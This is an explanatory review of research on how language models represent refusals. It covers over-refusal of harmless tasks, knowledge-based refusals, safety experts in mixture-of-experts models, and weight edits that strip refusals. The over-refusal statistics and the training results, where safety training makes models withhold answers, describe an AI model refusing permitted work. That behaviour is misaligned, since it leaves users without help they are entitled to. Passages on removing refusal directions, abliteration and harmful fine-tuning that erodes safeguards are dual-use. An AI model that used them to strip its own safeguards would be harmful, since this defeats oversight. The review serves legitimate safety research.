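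The best order may also depend on the task. Either task could come first in the copying experiment, but order mattered in a second experiment, where four-layer models learned invented sentences that sometimes broke a set of rules, such as one that everyone called Alice must be a builder. Fine-tuning on correct sentences then removed nearly all violations from the models' free-form text, but prompts designed to trigger a rule still exposed differences. Models that had seen few violations early and many late broke the rules less often than models trained with a constant 40% violations. Models that had seen the reverse order broke them about as often as models trained with a constant 80%.

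### Entangled biology and reused neurons

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a related experiment on real text in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. Unlearning means training a model to lose a body of knowledge, in this case biology. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and varied how separately each one stored biology. The share of training steps in which biology articles could change only a small set of reserved parameters ranged from none in the first model to all in the sixth. During those steps, they switched off the reserved set for a tenth of the other articles. As the share of these steps grew, the models' vectors for biology moved away from those for other subjects.

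The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same amount of forgetting. Under two of the methods, the most separated models suffered about a quarter as much damage as the ordinary model. Under the third, the ordinary model suffered only about 1.3 times as much damage as the most separated models, and the error margins overlapped. For medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, damage across the models followed the same order under two methods and showed no clear order under the other.

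Both experiments found larger side effects where two tasks or subjects shared more structure. But the balanced copying models soon recovered the kept task, which suggests that refusals had mostly hidden it. Unlearning, however, made the Wikipedia models worse at predicting text. Neither experiment varied only the amount of sharing, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. Their training method also concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters, which could make it easier to remove even if the representations overlapped.

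Fine-tuning also seems to build on existing parts in larger models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. Their test models had been deliberately trained to have unwanted behaviours, such as backdoors, which a hidden cue sets off. None of these behaviours was refusal, so the result makes it plausible that safety training also reuses existing functions, but does not test this.

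The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), gives an example of how reuse could link distant subjects. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. If safety training weakened this neuron to discourage help with password cracking, the model's answers about the Bible could suffer too. The damage would probably be slight, because making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons.

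### Defining the refusal direction

In large models, researchers more often study directions than circuits. They usually define the refusal direction as a difference of means. At a given layer, they average the model's activations over harmful prompts that it refuses, average them again over harmless prompts that it answers, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmless, answered)

Subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones cancels whatever the two groups have in common and leaves a single direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that this direction has a causal effect on whether models refuse harmful requests.

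But the subtraction keeps every difference between the groups, including those that have nothing to do with refusing. In the two-number residual stream from the first section, the first number measures "virus" and the second measures "refuse". If the refused prompts are about dangerous viruses and average (3, 4), while the answered prompts are about cooking and average (0, 0), the difference is (3, 4). Scaled to length one, this is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps heavily with the virus direction. If the answered prompts are instead harmless virology questions that average (3, 0), the difference is (0, 4), which points only in the refusal direction. The model is the same in both cases, so an apparent overlap between refusal and a subject can come from the choice of prompts.

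### Over-refusals vary by task

The same method can produce a direction for over-refusal:

v = mean(harmless, refused) − mean(harmless, answered)

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and decryption, with ordinary, sensitive or harmful content. If the model refused to classify a violent sentence as positive or negative, for example, they counted it as an over-refusal, because the task itself is harmless.

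At layer 17, the two directions had a cosine of 0.41. Both were computed by subtracting the same average, which can itself create overlap, so the cosine is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem. If the three group averages were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine would be 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common. Over-refusals lay much closer to the answered prompts than harmful refusals did, so this effect is probably smaller here, but not zero.

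The activations mostly clustered by task, such as translation or sentiment, and the over-refused prompts were in these task clusters rather than with the harmful prompts. The refusal rate also depended heavily on the task. In a larger set of twelve tasks, the model over-refused 36.7% of the harmless translation prompts and 24.0% of requests for keywords, but only 1.6% of requests to label parts of speech and 0.5% of requests to shuffle words. All of these tasks only process text the user supplies, so a sensitive subject cannot fully explain the refusals.

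Maskey and colleagues tested whether one direction is enough by computing a separate direction for each task and measuring how much of each set the best single direction captures. The table gives the results for the twelve tasks.

| Model | Harmful refusals captured | Over-refusals captured | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | between 0.67 and 0.90 |
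| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 0.90 |

Harmful refusals share a direction in all three models. Over-refusals are clearly more varied only in Llama, and even there the cosine rose from 0.41 to 0.67 when more tasks were included. The 0.41 is a poor estimate for over-refusal in general because all 48 over-refusals in the original five-task set came from two tasks, sentiment analysis and translation.

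Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, but not its weights. Steering against the general refusal direction lowered over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but it lowered refusals of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. A method that adapts to the task lowered over-refusals from 55% to 0% and refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 30%. It was more selective, but it still removed more than half of the correct refusals. The comparison uses single runs and measures only refusals, not translation quality.

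Maskey and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input. The probes distinguished over-refusals from harmful refusals almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. They warn that this may mean very little, because the two groups of prompts came from different datasets and used different words. A probe could score well just by detecting the vocabulary. The difference in wording also affects the two directions, so it may account for some of the angle between them.

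No single component seems to control over-refusal in Llama. Replacing the output of one attention head at a time turned at most 3 of 49 over-refusals into answers. In the two-layer copying models, the attention keys alone could cause a refusal, but this result may not carry over to a model of Llama's size.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also refuse when they cannot know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these refusals use the same mechanism as refusals of harmful requests. If they do, safety training could make a model more reluctant to answer ordinary factual questions.

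Their method gives each kind of refusal its own matched control, which avoids the main weakness of the previous comparison. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts with nearly the same wording. In a given set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which nobody can know, and another for the number of a real private individual, which the model should not give out. The other two prompts are controls that ask about similar targets but raise neither problem. Subtracting each control from its partner removes most of the effect of topic and wording. They kept only the sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended, so the results describe only clear cases.

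The two refusal directions had a peak cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 in the six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Since the two directions do not share a baseline, this is much better evidence of a common component than the 0.41 for over-refusals. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line halfway between them, which is the same result in another form. If the cosine between two directions is c, each has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with the halfway line, which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79.

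A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but a probe trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two kinds of refusal became clear only in the last layers. There, the common direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two kinds separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

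Their training runs give more direct evidence of coupling. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset that teaches it to decline questions it cannot answer and on another that teaches it to refuse harmful requests but not harmless requests that resemble them. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TriviaQA consists of ordinary factual questions.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA refused | Harmless XSTest refused |
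|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge only | 65.5% | 42.3% | 51.6% | 39.7% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 57.4% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 32.3% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 42.2% | 49.5% | 74.8% |
| Both mixed together | 55.4% | 52.3% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 16.0% |

Safety training alone nearly doubled the share of trivia questions that the model refused. Correct answers fell by 14.6 points and refusals rose by 15.1, while wrong answers hardly changed. Refusals also rose in Qwen (from 24.5% to 40.0%) and Gemma (from 12.2% to 41.9%). Knowledge training also affected refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, but less consistently. Llama and Qwen refused many more of them, while Gemma refused somewhat fewer.

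Training order mattered a great deal. When safety training came second, Llama kept most of its correct trivia answers and nearly all of its MMLU score. When safety training came first, Llama's correct trivia answers fell by 21 points, and the model refused almost three quarters of the harmless XSTest prompts and 82% of Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. The other two models also did worse on all of these measures when safety training came first, though Qwen's correct trivia answers fell by only 4 points.

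Most of the loss on TriviaQA looks like withheld knowledge. After safety and then knowledge training, Llama answered fewer questions, but 84% of its answers were correct, compared with 76% before any of this training. The loss on GSM8K may also be partly withheld knowledge. Knowledge training alone lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 42.3%, and safety training afterwards raised it to 66.6%. A safety dataset is unlikely to have retaught that much arithmetic, although the reasoning in its example responses may have helped. Withholding is a less likely explanation for the 16-point drop on MMLU under the worse training order, since multiple-choice questions avoid most refusals. That drop could be real damage, or something like the harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

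Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses responses broadly when it comes before knowledge training, because the model has not yet learned to be selective. A simpler explanation for the XSTest results is that the last training stage has the most influence. When safety training came last, Llama's over-refusal rate was close to its rate after safety training alone, and when knowledge training came last, it was closer to its rate after knowledge training alone. The safety data included helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so ending with it would reduce over-refusal in either case. The study reports only one checkpoint for each setting, which is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

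### One refusal direction or many

Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models can encode harmfulness separately from refusal, which complicates the picture of a single direction. A model might therefore refuse a harmless virology question because it misclassifies the question as harmful, or it might classify the question as harmless and refuse anyway. Better examples of harmless virology would address the first problem directly but might do less for the second.

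Wollschläger and colleagues, also in 2025, found many refusal directions, which together form a cone. This can be reconciled with the earlier results. Suppose that two directions 50 degrees apart both lead to refusals. A difference of means over a mixed set of prompts would find roughly the direction midway between them, which has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with each. Interventions along that direction would affect both kinds of refusal, so a researcher could easily conclude that there was only one refusal direction.

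Braun and colleagues (2025), cited by Maskey and colleagues, found that directions computed from different subsets of the same behaviour diverged substantially across 36 categories. This may be the most relevant result for specialist subjects. A separate refusal direction for each subject would help a developer reduce refusals in virology without affecting those about weapons. But a direction computed by comparing refused virology prompts with answered prompts may also capture part of what the model knows about viruses, unless the answered prompts are about viruses too.

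## Refusal and knowledge in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models could hold knowledge of a subject and refusals about it in the same parameters. This would happen if, for example, the router sent virology questions to a few experts and safety training taught those experts to produce refusals. *Abliteration at the Hybrid Frontier*, a self-published 2026 report on the 122-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5, claims that the experts that hold knowledge of a subject also produce the refusals to questions about it.

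The idea is plausible because a training example changes each chosen expert in proportion to its weight and does not change the others. In the four-expert layer from the first section, A had a weight of 0.73, B had 0.27, and C and D did not run. Training the model to refuse that prompt would, other things being equal, change A nearly three times as much as B and leave C and D unchanged. If A and B held the most knowledge of virology, safety training on dangerous virology questions would store refusals in them too. But the loss applies to the words of the refusal, and the router may send "I'm sorry" to the same experts whatever the subject. The experts that processed the question receive only an indirect signal, through attention.

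The Qwen report adds little evidence. It describes experts that store chemistry knowledge and also produce refusals to harmful chemistry questions, and experts that do the same for cybersecurity. It concludes that removing the refusals would also remove the knowledge. But it doesn't give the number of prompts, the overlap between the two sets of experts, or any score for chemistry knowledge. It withholds implementation details, which is reasonable for work on removing safeguards, but an overlap figure would carry much less risk, and readers can't check the claim without one.

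The report also attributes the refusals' durability to DPO, but it doesn't examine the model before DPO. It compares the model only with a larger Qwen model whose refusals were easier to separate from its other abilities. That model had also had 22.5% of its experts pruned (removed to save memory), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO.

Even a large overlap would not prove the claim, because a router that chose experts purely by subject would send every chemistry question, harmful or not, to the same experts. Those experts would be active whenever the model refused a chemistry question, even if the attention layers alone produced the refusal. Routing does seem to work roughly like this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RASET* that routing changes much more with a request's topic than with its harmful intent or with whether the model refuses. Their comparison of intent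 used only seven pairs of prompts, and they did not measure knowledge by subject.

### What would confirm the claim

A proper test would compare harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject. Otherwise, as with refusal directions, a difference in subject can be mistaken for a difference in refusal. Researchers would then switch off the experts for that subject and measure refusals and knowledge separately. Because switching off any frequently used expert may disrupt the model, they would also need to switch off randomly chosen experts that the router uses equally often, for comparison.

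The table shows how the results might look, with invented figures.

| Experts switched off | Harmful chemistry requests refused | Ordinary chemistry questions right | Harmful hacking requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Random experts, equally busy | 87% | 66% | 87% |
| Chemistry experts, if the claim is true | 50% | 40% | 87% |
| Chemistry experts, if they hold only knowledge | 87% | 40% | 87% |
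| Experts for refusing in general | 50% | 66% | 50% |

A study that measured only refusals of chemistry requests could not distinguish chemistry experts that also produce refusals from experts that produce refusals in general, because the result would be 50% in both cases. Distinguishing them requires the knowledge score and the refusals in a second subject. No study described here ran the whole test, but several ran parts of it.

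### How far experts specialise

The claim depends on a subject having its own experts, which is partly true. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, often within one domain. Experts in early layers tend to join pieces of words, while those in deeper layers retrieve domain knowledge. One expert in OLMoE, a small open model, handles patent and legal citations.

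Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts, at individual neurons. They measured how much each neuron contributes to a layer's output on a given kind of text:

importance = √(Σ (p a)²) × ‖w‖, summed over all tokens

Here p is the weight that the router gives the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation, and w is the vector it writes to the residual stream. Neurons in experts that the router never picks score zero. The researchers scored every neuron in six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, then selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text.

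Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. So the models have neurons that matter mainly for medicine or mathematics, but these neurons are spread over experts that also serve other domains. On average, between 13% and 23% of experts held an unusually large share of a domain's own neurons, and the router sent that domain's text to them disproportionately often. Experts therefore specialize in a domain to varying degrees. If safety training changed such an expert, it could also affect the other domains the expert serves.

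In the same study, multiple-choice questions and free-form tasks from the same category shared only about 35% of their top neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. A model could therefore keep its multiple-choice score in medicine after losing some of the neurons it uses to write medical answers.

Zhou and colleagues found that post-training hardly changed how neurons ranked by importance. The median correlation between rankings at successive checkpoints was 0.997 to 0.998 during post-training, compared with 0.842 to 0.939 during pretraining. This fits the view that safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place. However, a neuron can keep its rank while its output changes, and the study did not look at refusals.

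### Experts that matter for refusals

Several studies describe "safety-critical experts", on which a model's refusals are thought to depend. *SAFEX* (2025) identified 12 experts, out of 6,144 in Qwen3-MoE, that seemed to control safe responses. Switching them off lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 93.6% to 71.6%. In three other models, switching off two to five experts lowered the rate by about 20 to 22 percentage points.

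The 12 experts are only 0.2% of the total, but the researchers chose them from among the experts most active on harmful requests. They probably did far more than 0.2% of the computation, so removing them might have disturbed many kinds of behaviour. The main results include no run that removed 12 other equally active experts, and no test of the model's remaining knowledge of any subject. The model also kept more than three quarters of its refusals, so most of them did not depend on those 12 experts.

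*SAFEX* distinguishes these experts from others that seem to detect harmful content. Simple classifiers recognised harmful prompts better from the detecting experts' outputs than from those of randomly chosen neighbours. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found less concentration. They gave three models harmful and harmless prompts and recorded which expert the router ranked first for each token. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a few experts ranked first much more often on one kind of prompt than on the other, which made them look like safety experts.

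But GPT-OSS uses four experts per token and gives them nearly equal weights, with the first weighted only about 1.1 times as much as the fourth. Suppose the weights are 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, and a slightly different prompt swaps the first two. A count of top-weighted experts would record a different expert, although the model is still using the same four with almost the same weights.

Marbut and colleagues therefore repeated the count with all the chosen experts. They measured concentration with entropy, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives averages over three system-prompt settings.

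| Model | Experts used per token | Entropy, first-ranked expert only | Entropy, all chosen experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4 of 32 | 1.48 | 2.04 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 2.05 | 2.95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 3.23 | 3.19 |

Entropy rose by 38% in GPT-OSS and 44% in OLMoE, but stayed about the same in Mixtral, which had shown little concentration. Some increase is expected, because counting four or eight experts per token instead of one gives more experts a share. The result shows that first-place counts exaggerate the concentration, but it doesn't rule out safety experts.

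The study also included a comparison with randomly chosen experts, which the *SAFEX* refusal results lack. The researchers intervened on single experts and measured how much refusals changed. Experts with large routing differences had significantly stronger effects than randomly chosen ones in GPT-OSS, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. An expert that the router selects more often for harmful prompts is therefore not necessarily one that makes the model refuse them.

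### Refusal signals outside the experts

A layer's output combines the outputs of its experts with what attention and earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Marbut and colleagues compared intervening on this whole output with intervening on only the experts' outputs at the same place in the model. On average, the expert interventions achieved 54% to 61% of the effect of intervening on the whole output. When the researchers chose the best place for each kind of intervention, the figure rose to 78%. They conclude that part of the refusal signal bypasses the experts.

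A single expert produced 95% to 100% of the full effect in OLMoE, but between 1% and 49% in Mixtral, depending on the system prompt. System prompts with safety instructions lowered this share in both Mixtral and GPT-OSS. Attention carries information from the system prompt to later tokens, so refusals that depend on such instructions may rely more on attention and less on the experts.

The evidence that part of the refusal signal bypasses the experts is better for Mixtral than for GPT-OSS. After the single-expert intervention at the same place, GPT-OSS refused only 3% of harmful requests, but 59% of its responses neither refused nor answered. The intervention seems to have broken the text, so the low percentage of answered requests doesn't show that the refusal signal survived elsewhere. Mixtral still refused 48% of the requests after the equivalent intervention, as one would expect with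 a bypass.

If refusals depend partly on attention, no single expert can account for the whole coupling between refusal and knowledge of a subject. Experts that encode chemistry knowledge might still contribute to refusals about chemistry, but Marbut and colleagues did not sort their prompts by subject or test the models' knowledge.

### How fine-tuning shifts routing

Fine-tuning can change a model's refusals by changing which experts process a request. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, call this change "safety routing drift". For a harmful prompt, they measure it in each layer as

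drift = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), summed over all experts i

where p_i is the weight that the router of the original safety-trained model gives expert i, and q_i is the weight after fine-tuning. If the weights of three experts change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the drift is about 0.18. If nothing changes, it is zero.

The researchers fine-tuned three models separately on two datasets. The first had about 5,500 ordinary instructions, and the second had 5,000 examples of a harmless task mixed with 500 harmful examples. The routing of harmful prompts drifted in both cases, but more with the second dataset. The models gave more unsafe answers as the routing drifted. A company could therefore weaken a model's refusals even if it fine-tunes the model only on harmless text.

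SafeMoE, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, adds the drift to the training loss as a penalty:

L = L_task + average drift over a set of harmful prompts and all layers

The set contains 100 harmful prompts. To save computation, the method mostly trains on the task as usual and works on the penalty once per pass through the data.

A temperature τ determines which experts the penalty protects most. The method divides the router's scores by τ before turning them into weights. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top expert has a weight of 0.67 at τ = 1 and 0.87 at τ = 0.5, so a lower temperature makes the penalty depend more on the highest-ranked experts, which Kim and colleagues regard as the ones critical for safety.

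Each cell in the table gives the value before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning with SafeMoE. The ability score is ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference text) for summaries, exact matches for SQL, and accuracy on MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) for the last two rows.

| Model and training data | Ability score | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
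| OLMoE, summaries plus harmful examples | 31.8, 49.3, 48.9 | 0%, 62%, 5% |
| OLMoE, SQL plus harmful examples | 43.0, 58.5, 59.0 | 0%, 64%, 17% |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite, SQL plus harmful examples | 29.6, 70.1, 69.1 | 0%, 72%, 4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, harmful examples only | 85.4, 77.5, 79.6 | 2%, 84%, 7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, harmful examples only | 78.9, 66.5, 78.4 | 7%, 78%, 8% |

SafeMoE preserved most of the models' safety and nearly all of the improvement on the task. Task performance fell only slightly, partly because the researchers chose the lowest temperature that reduced it by no more than 1%. SafeMoE also prevented almost all of the 12-point drop on MMLU-Redux in Mixtral, but only about 2 points of the 8-point drop in GPT-OSS. Kim and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps a model from overfitting to the harmful examples.

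These results make it likely that routing matters for refusals, but they do not isolate its effect. The router computes its scores from the residual stream, so fine-tuning can keep the penalty low by leaving the residual stream vectors for harmful prompts close to their original values. That would help preserve refusals even if the choice of experts had no effect.

The safety score also can't detect over-refusal, because it covers only harmful prompts, and the MMLU-Redux average can mask a loss in one subject. These two effects matter most for coupling.

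### Changing the route or changing the expert

SafeMoE assumes that the original model's routing is worth preserving, but safety training can use routing as a shortcut. Suppose expert A tends to comply with disguised harmful requests, while expert B refuses them. Training can correct A or change the router to send such requests to B. Both lower the loss, but the second leaves A as unsafe as before, and a request with a new disguise may be routed to it.

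Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested whether this happens. They trained all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards), then forced the trained model to use the original model's routing while it read each prompt. On three kinds of jailbreak, the share of harmless responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61%; the original model's share was 10–47%. Training had therefore partly corrected the experts, but much of the improvement depended on the new routes.

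Their own method, RASA, trains the experts and the router in turn. It looks for experts that are more active when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the same request in plain words. With the router frozen, it trains only these experts to refuse. It then freezes all the experts and trains the router to send the disguised request along the same route as the plain one. (Liang and colleagues also call the experts they select "safety-critical", but they mean experts that need repair, whereas Kim and colleagues mean experts that already protect the model.)

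When the researchers forced the original routing on models trained with RASA, the share of harmless responses stayed at 94% to 96%. This comparison somewhat favours RASA. Training all parameters had changed the routing five to nine times as much as RASA had, so restoring the original routing disturbed the model trained that way much more.

RASA also caused much less over-refusal. The table compares RASA with training all parameters for each kind of jailbreak in the training data, with the RASA result first in each cell. Before training, OLMoE scored 62% on GSM8K and 38% on MMLU and refused 17% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Qwen3-MoE scored 94% and 74% and refused 5%.

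| Model and kind of jailbreak | GSM8K | MMLU | Harmless XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, scrambled text | 66%, 19% | 39%, 32% | 12%, 72% |
| OLMoE, nested stories | 64%, 1% | 42%, 0% | 12%, 100% |
| OLMoE, persuasion | 64%, 37% | 38%, 37% | 24%, 74% |
| Qwen3-MoE, scrambled text | 94%, 88% | 79%, 75% | 12%, 50% |
| Qwen3-MoE, nested stories | 92%, 92% | 80%, 75% | 9%, 74% |
| Qwen3-MoE, persuasion | 91%, 48% | 80%, 63% | 16%, 97% |

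After all its parameters were trained on nested stories, OLMoE scored 0% on MMLU, far below chance, so it must have stopped giving usable answers. It also refused every harmless XSTest prompt, so it was probably refusing the MMLU questions too. Its GSM8K score of 1% therefore shows very little about its arithmetic. After training on persuasion, OLMoE lost 25 points on GSM8K but only one on MMLU, a pattern that also looks more like withheld ability than lost knowledge.

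### How many experts to train

RASA worked best when it selected about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, or 6 to 10 of 64 in OLMoE. The models learned refusal less reliably when it selected fewer experts, and they lost general ability and refused more harmless prompts when it selected more. Larger selections could cause these last two problems by including experts that matter more for ordinary tasks, though more training of any kind might have the same effect.

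When Liang and colleagues instead trained an equal number of randomly chosen experts, the models still learned to resist the kind of jailbreak in the training data. But they refused 34% to 93% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 9% to 24% for the selected experts. Almost any set of experts seems able to learn to refuse. The choice of experts mostly affects how often the models refuse harmless requests.

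Liang and colleagues offer another test as proof that the selected experts are responsible for the improvement. Restoring these experts' original parameters in OLMoE lowered the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring equally many random experts lowered it only to 92%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because RASA had trained only the experts it selected, so most of the random experts had never changed and restoring them could do little. The test shows where RASA stored the new refusals, but it doesn't show where the original model's refusals were stored.

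The experts that RASA selects for training may not be the ones that hold domain knowledge. In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of them were in the first four of 16 layers, whereas *The Expert Strikes Back* places most domain experts in the middle and later layers. Experts in such early layers may respond more to the unusual wording of jailbreaks than to their subject. However, when Liang and colleagues averaged over all training batches before selecting experts, the selected experts were spread almost evenly across the layers, so the early concentration depends on the selection method.

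### What remains untested about subjects

The evidence suggests that some experts affect refusals more than others, particularly in GPT-OSS, and that routing contributes to refusals, but that attention and earlier layers also carry part of the signal. The experts' influence varies so much between models that a result from one may not hold for another.

It is still unknown whether the experts a model uses for a subject also contribute to refusals of questions about it. The studies of refusal mostly used harmful prompts from many subjects at once and measured knowledge, if at all, with averages such as MMLU. Zhou and colleagues separated medicine from other domains but did not test refusals. Researchers could combine the two approaches fairly easily by finding the experts that matter most for medicine, then measuring how much those experts contribute to refusals of harmful medical requests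 and to correct answers on harmless ones.

A test could plausibly find that refusal and domain knowledge share experts, because routing follows the topic and training changes only the experts that run. The sharing would probably be partial, since each expert serves several subjects and part of the refusal signal lies outside the experts. Partial sharing would still matter to anyone who edits an expert to change refusals, because the edit could also affect every subject the expert serves. Some developers reserve removable experts for hazardous knowledge from the start, rather than rely on how training happens to divide knowledge among experts.

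## What weight edits show about separating refusal from knowledge

If a model uses the same weights to refuse chemistry questions and to answer them, removing the refusals should make its chemistry worse. Researchers can test this by changing only the weights that seem to produce refusals and measuring the model's knowledge before and after. If refusals disappear and its scores don't fall, its knowledge did not depend on the weights they changed. If its scores fall, refusal and knowledge may share those weights, or the edit may have disrupted more than intended.

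An edit has to reduce refusals before unchanged capability scores can count as evidence that refusal is separable from knowledge, because an edit with no effect would leave the scores unchanged too. Scores can also rise after an edit, when the model starts to answer questions it used to refuse.

Most published edits remove the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on refused and answered prompts. Some change the weights permanently, and others change the activations while the model runs. The two methods can have identical effects on behaviour. But unlike a weight edit, a change to activations leaves everything the model learned in its weights, so a wrong answer afterwards shows only that the model can no longer use a fact.

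### Overlap between vectors

Suppose a model represents its knowledge of chemistry with a vector of length one, and the refusal direction is the horizontal axis. If the cosine between the two is 0.6, the chemistry vector is (0.6, 0.8). Removing everything along the refusal direction leaves (0, 0.8), which is 80% of the original length. If the cosine is 0.2, the chemistry vector is about (0.2, 0.98) and keeps 98% of its length. In general, a vector whose cosine with the removed direction is c keeps √(1 − c²) of its length, so a small overlap shortens it very little.

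But the remaining length does not determine what the model will do. Suppose the right answer to a question scores 1.0 before the edit and 0.8 after it, while the wrong answers keep their scores. If the best wrong answer scores 0.5, the model still answers correctly. If it scores 0.9, the model now answers incorrectly. The same 20% loss could therefore leave performance on easy questions unchanged but severely reduce it on hard ones.

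Later layers can also react to the change. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports that removing one refusal direction changed how strongly the model expressed another at right angles to it, even though the geometry suggests that it should have no effect. The paper proposes a stricter standard, "representational independence", under which removing one direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged throughout the network.

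*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) describes a possible case of such an interaction. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for politically sensitive topics had a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with the safety refusal direction, but Frank reports that removing the safety direction also removed the model's political censorship. The evidence is mixed, since about a third of the graded responses were still refusals after this edit, and Frank presents a shared mechanism only as a hypothesis.

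The overlap is hard to measure because the result can depend on the prompts used. In another model, GLM-4-9B, Frank found a cosine of 0.93 between the political and safety directions with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with a broader set. A researcher using only the first set would have expected editing one direction to strongly affect the other.

Overlap is still useful as a warning sign. In a case study in *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test for steering methods, greater overlap with capability-related directions seemed to explain why one method reduced capability more than another. But *FaithSteer-BENCH* also found that a shift could look coherent inside the model and still do unacceptable damage, so only testing the edited model's behaviour can show how much capability it has lost.

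### Edits that removed refusals at little cost

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) compares a broad and a narrow edit in four open-weight models. The broad edit changed every component that could contribute to the refusal direction, while the narrow edit changed only a subset that was enough to suppress most refusals. The table gives each model's original score and the change in percentage points after each edit.

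| Model | MMLU | Broad edit | Narrow edit | GSM8K | Broad edit | Narrow edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-Mini | 72.4% | −22.4 | −2.0 | 86.7% | −28.1 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1% | −1.5 | −0.6 | 46.3% | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5% | −0.7 | −0.3 | 89.6% | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 83.2% | −1.2 | −1.0 | 95.7% | −0.8 | −1.0 |

The researchers also measured how well each model predicted ordinary text, which makes twelve comparisons in total. The narrow edit did better in ten of them. But most of the differences are tiny, so the result for Phi4-Mini matters much more than the count.

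The narrow edit also suppressed slightly fewer refusals than the broad edit in most of the models, and a weaker edit would do less damage anyway. But that difference is too small to explain the result for Phi4-Mini, where the narrow edit kept about 93% of the broad edit's effect on refusals and avoided more than 90% of the loss on both tests. Most of the damage the broad edit did to that model therefore had little to do with refusing.

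Removing any direction might disturb a model a little, so a good experiment also removes a random direction as a control. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) separately removed the refusal direction and a random direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and tested each version on 1,000 MMLU questions. In five of the models, neither edit changed the score by more than 0.7 points. In Qwen3-32B, removing the refusal direction lowered the score from 74.7% to 72.6%, while removing the random direction left it at 74.8%. That net loss of 21 correct answers could be due to chance or to a small effect specific to the refusal direction.

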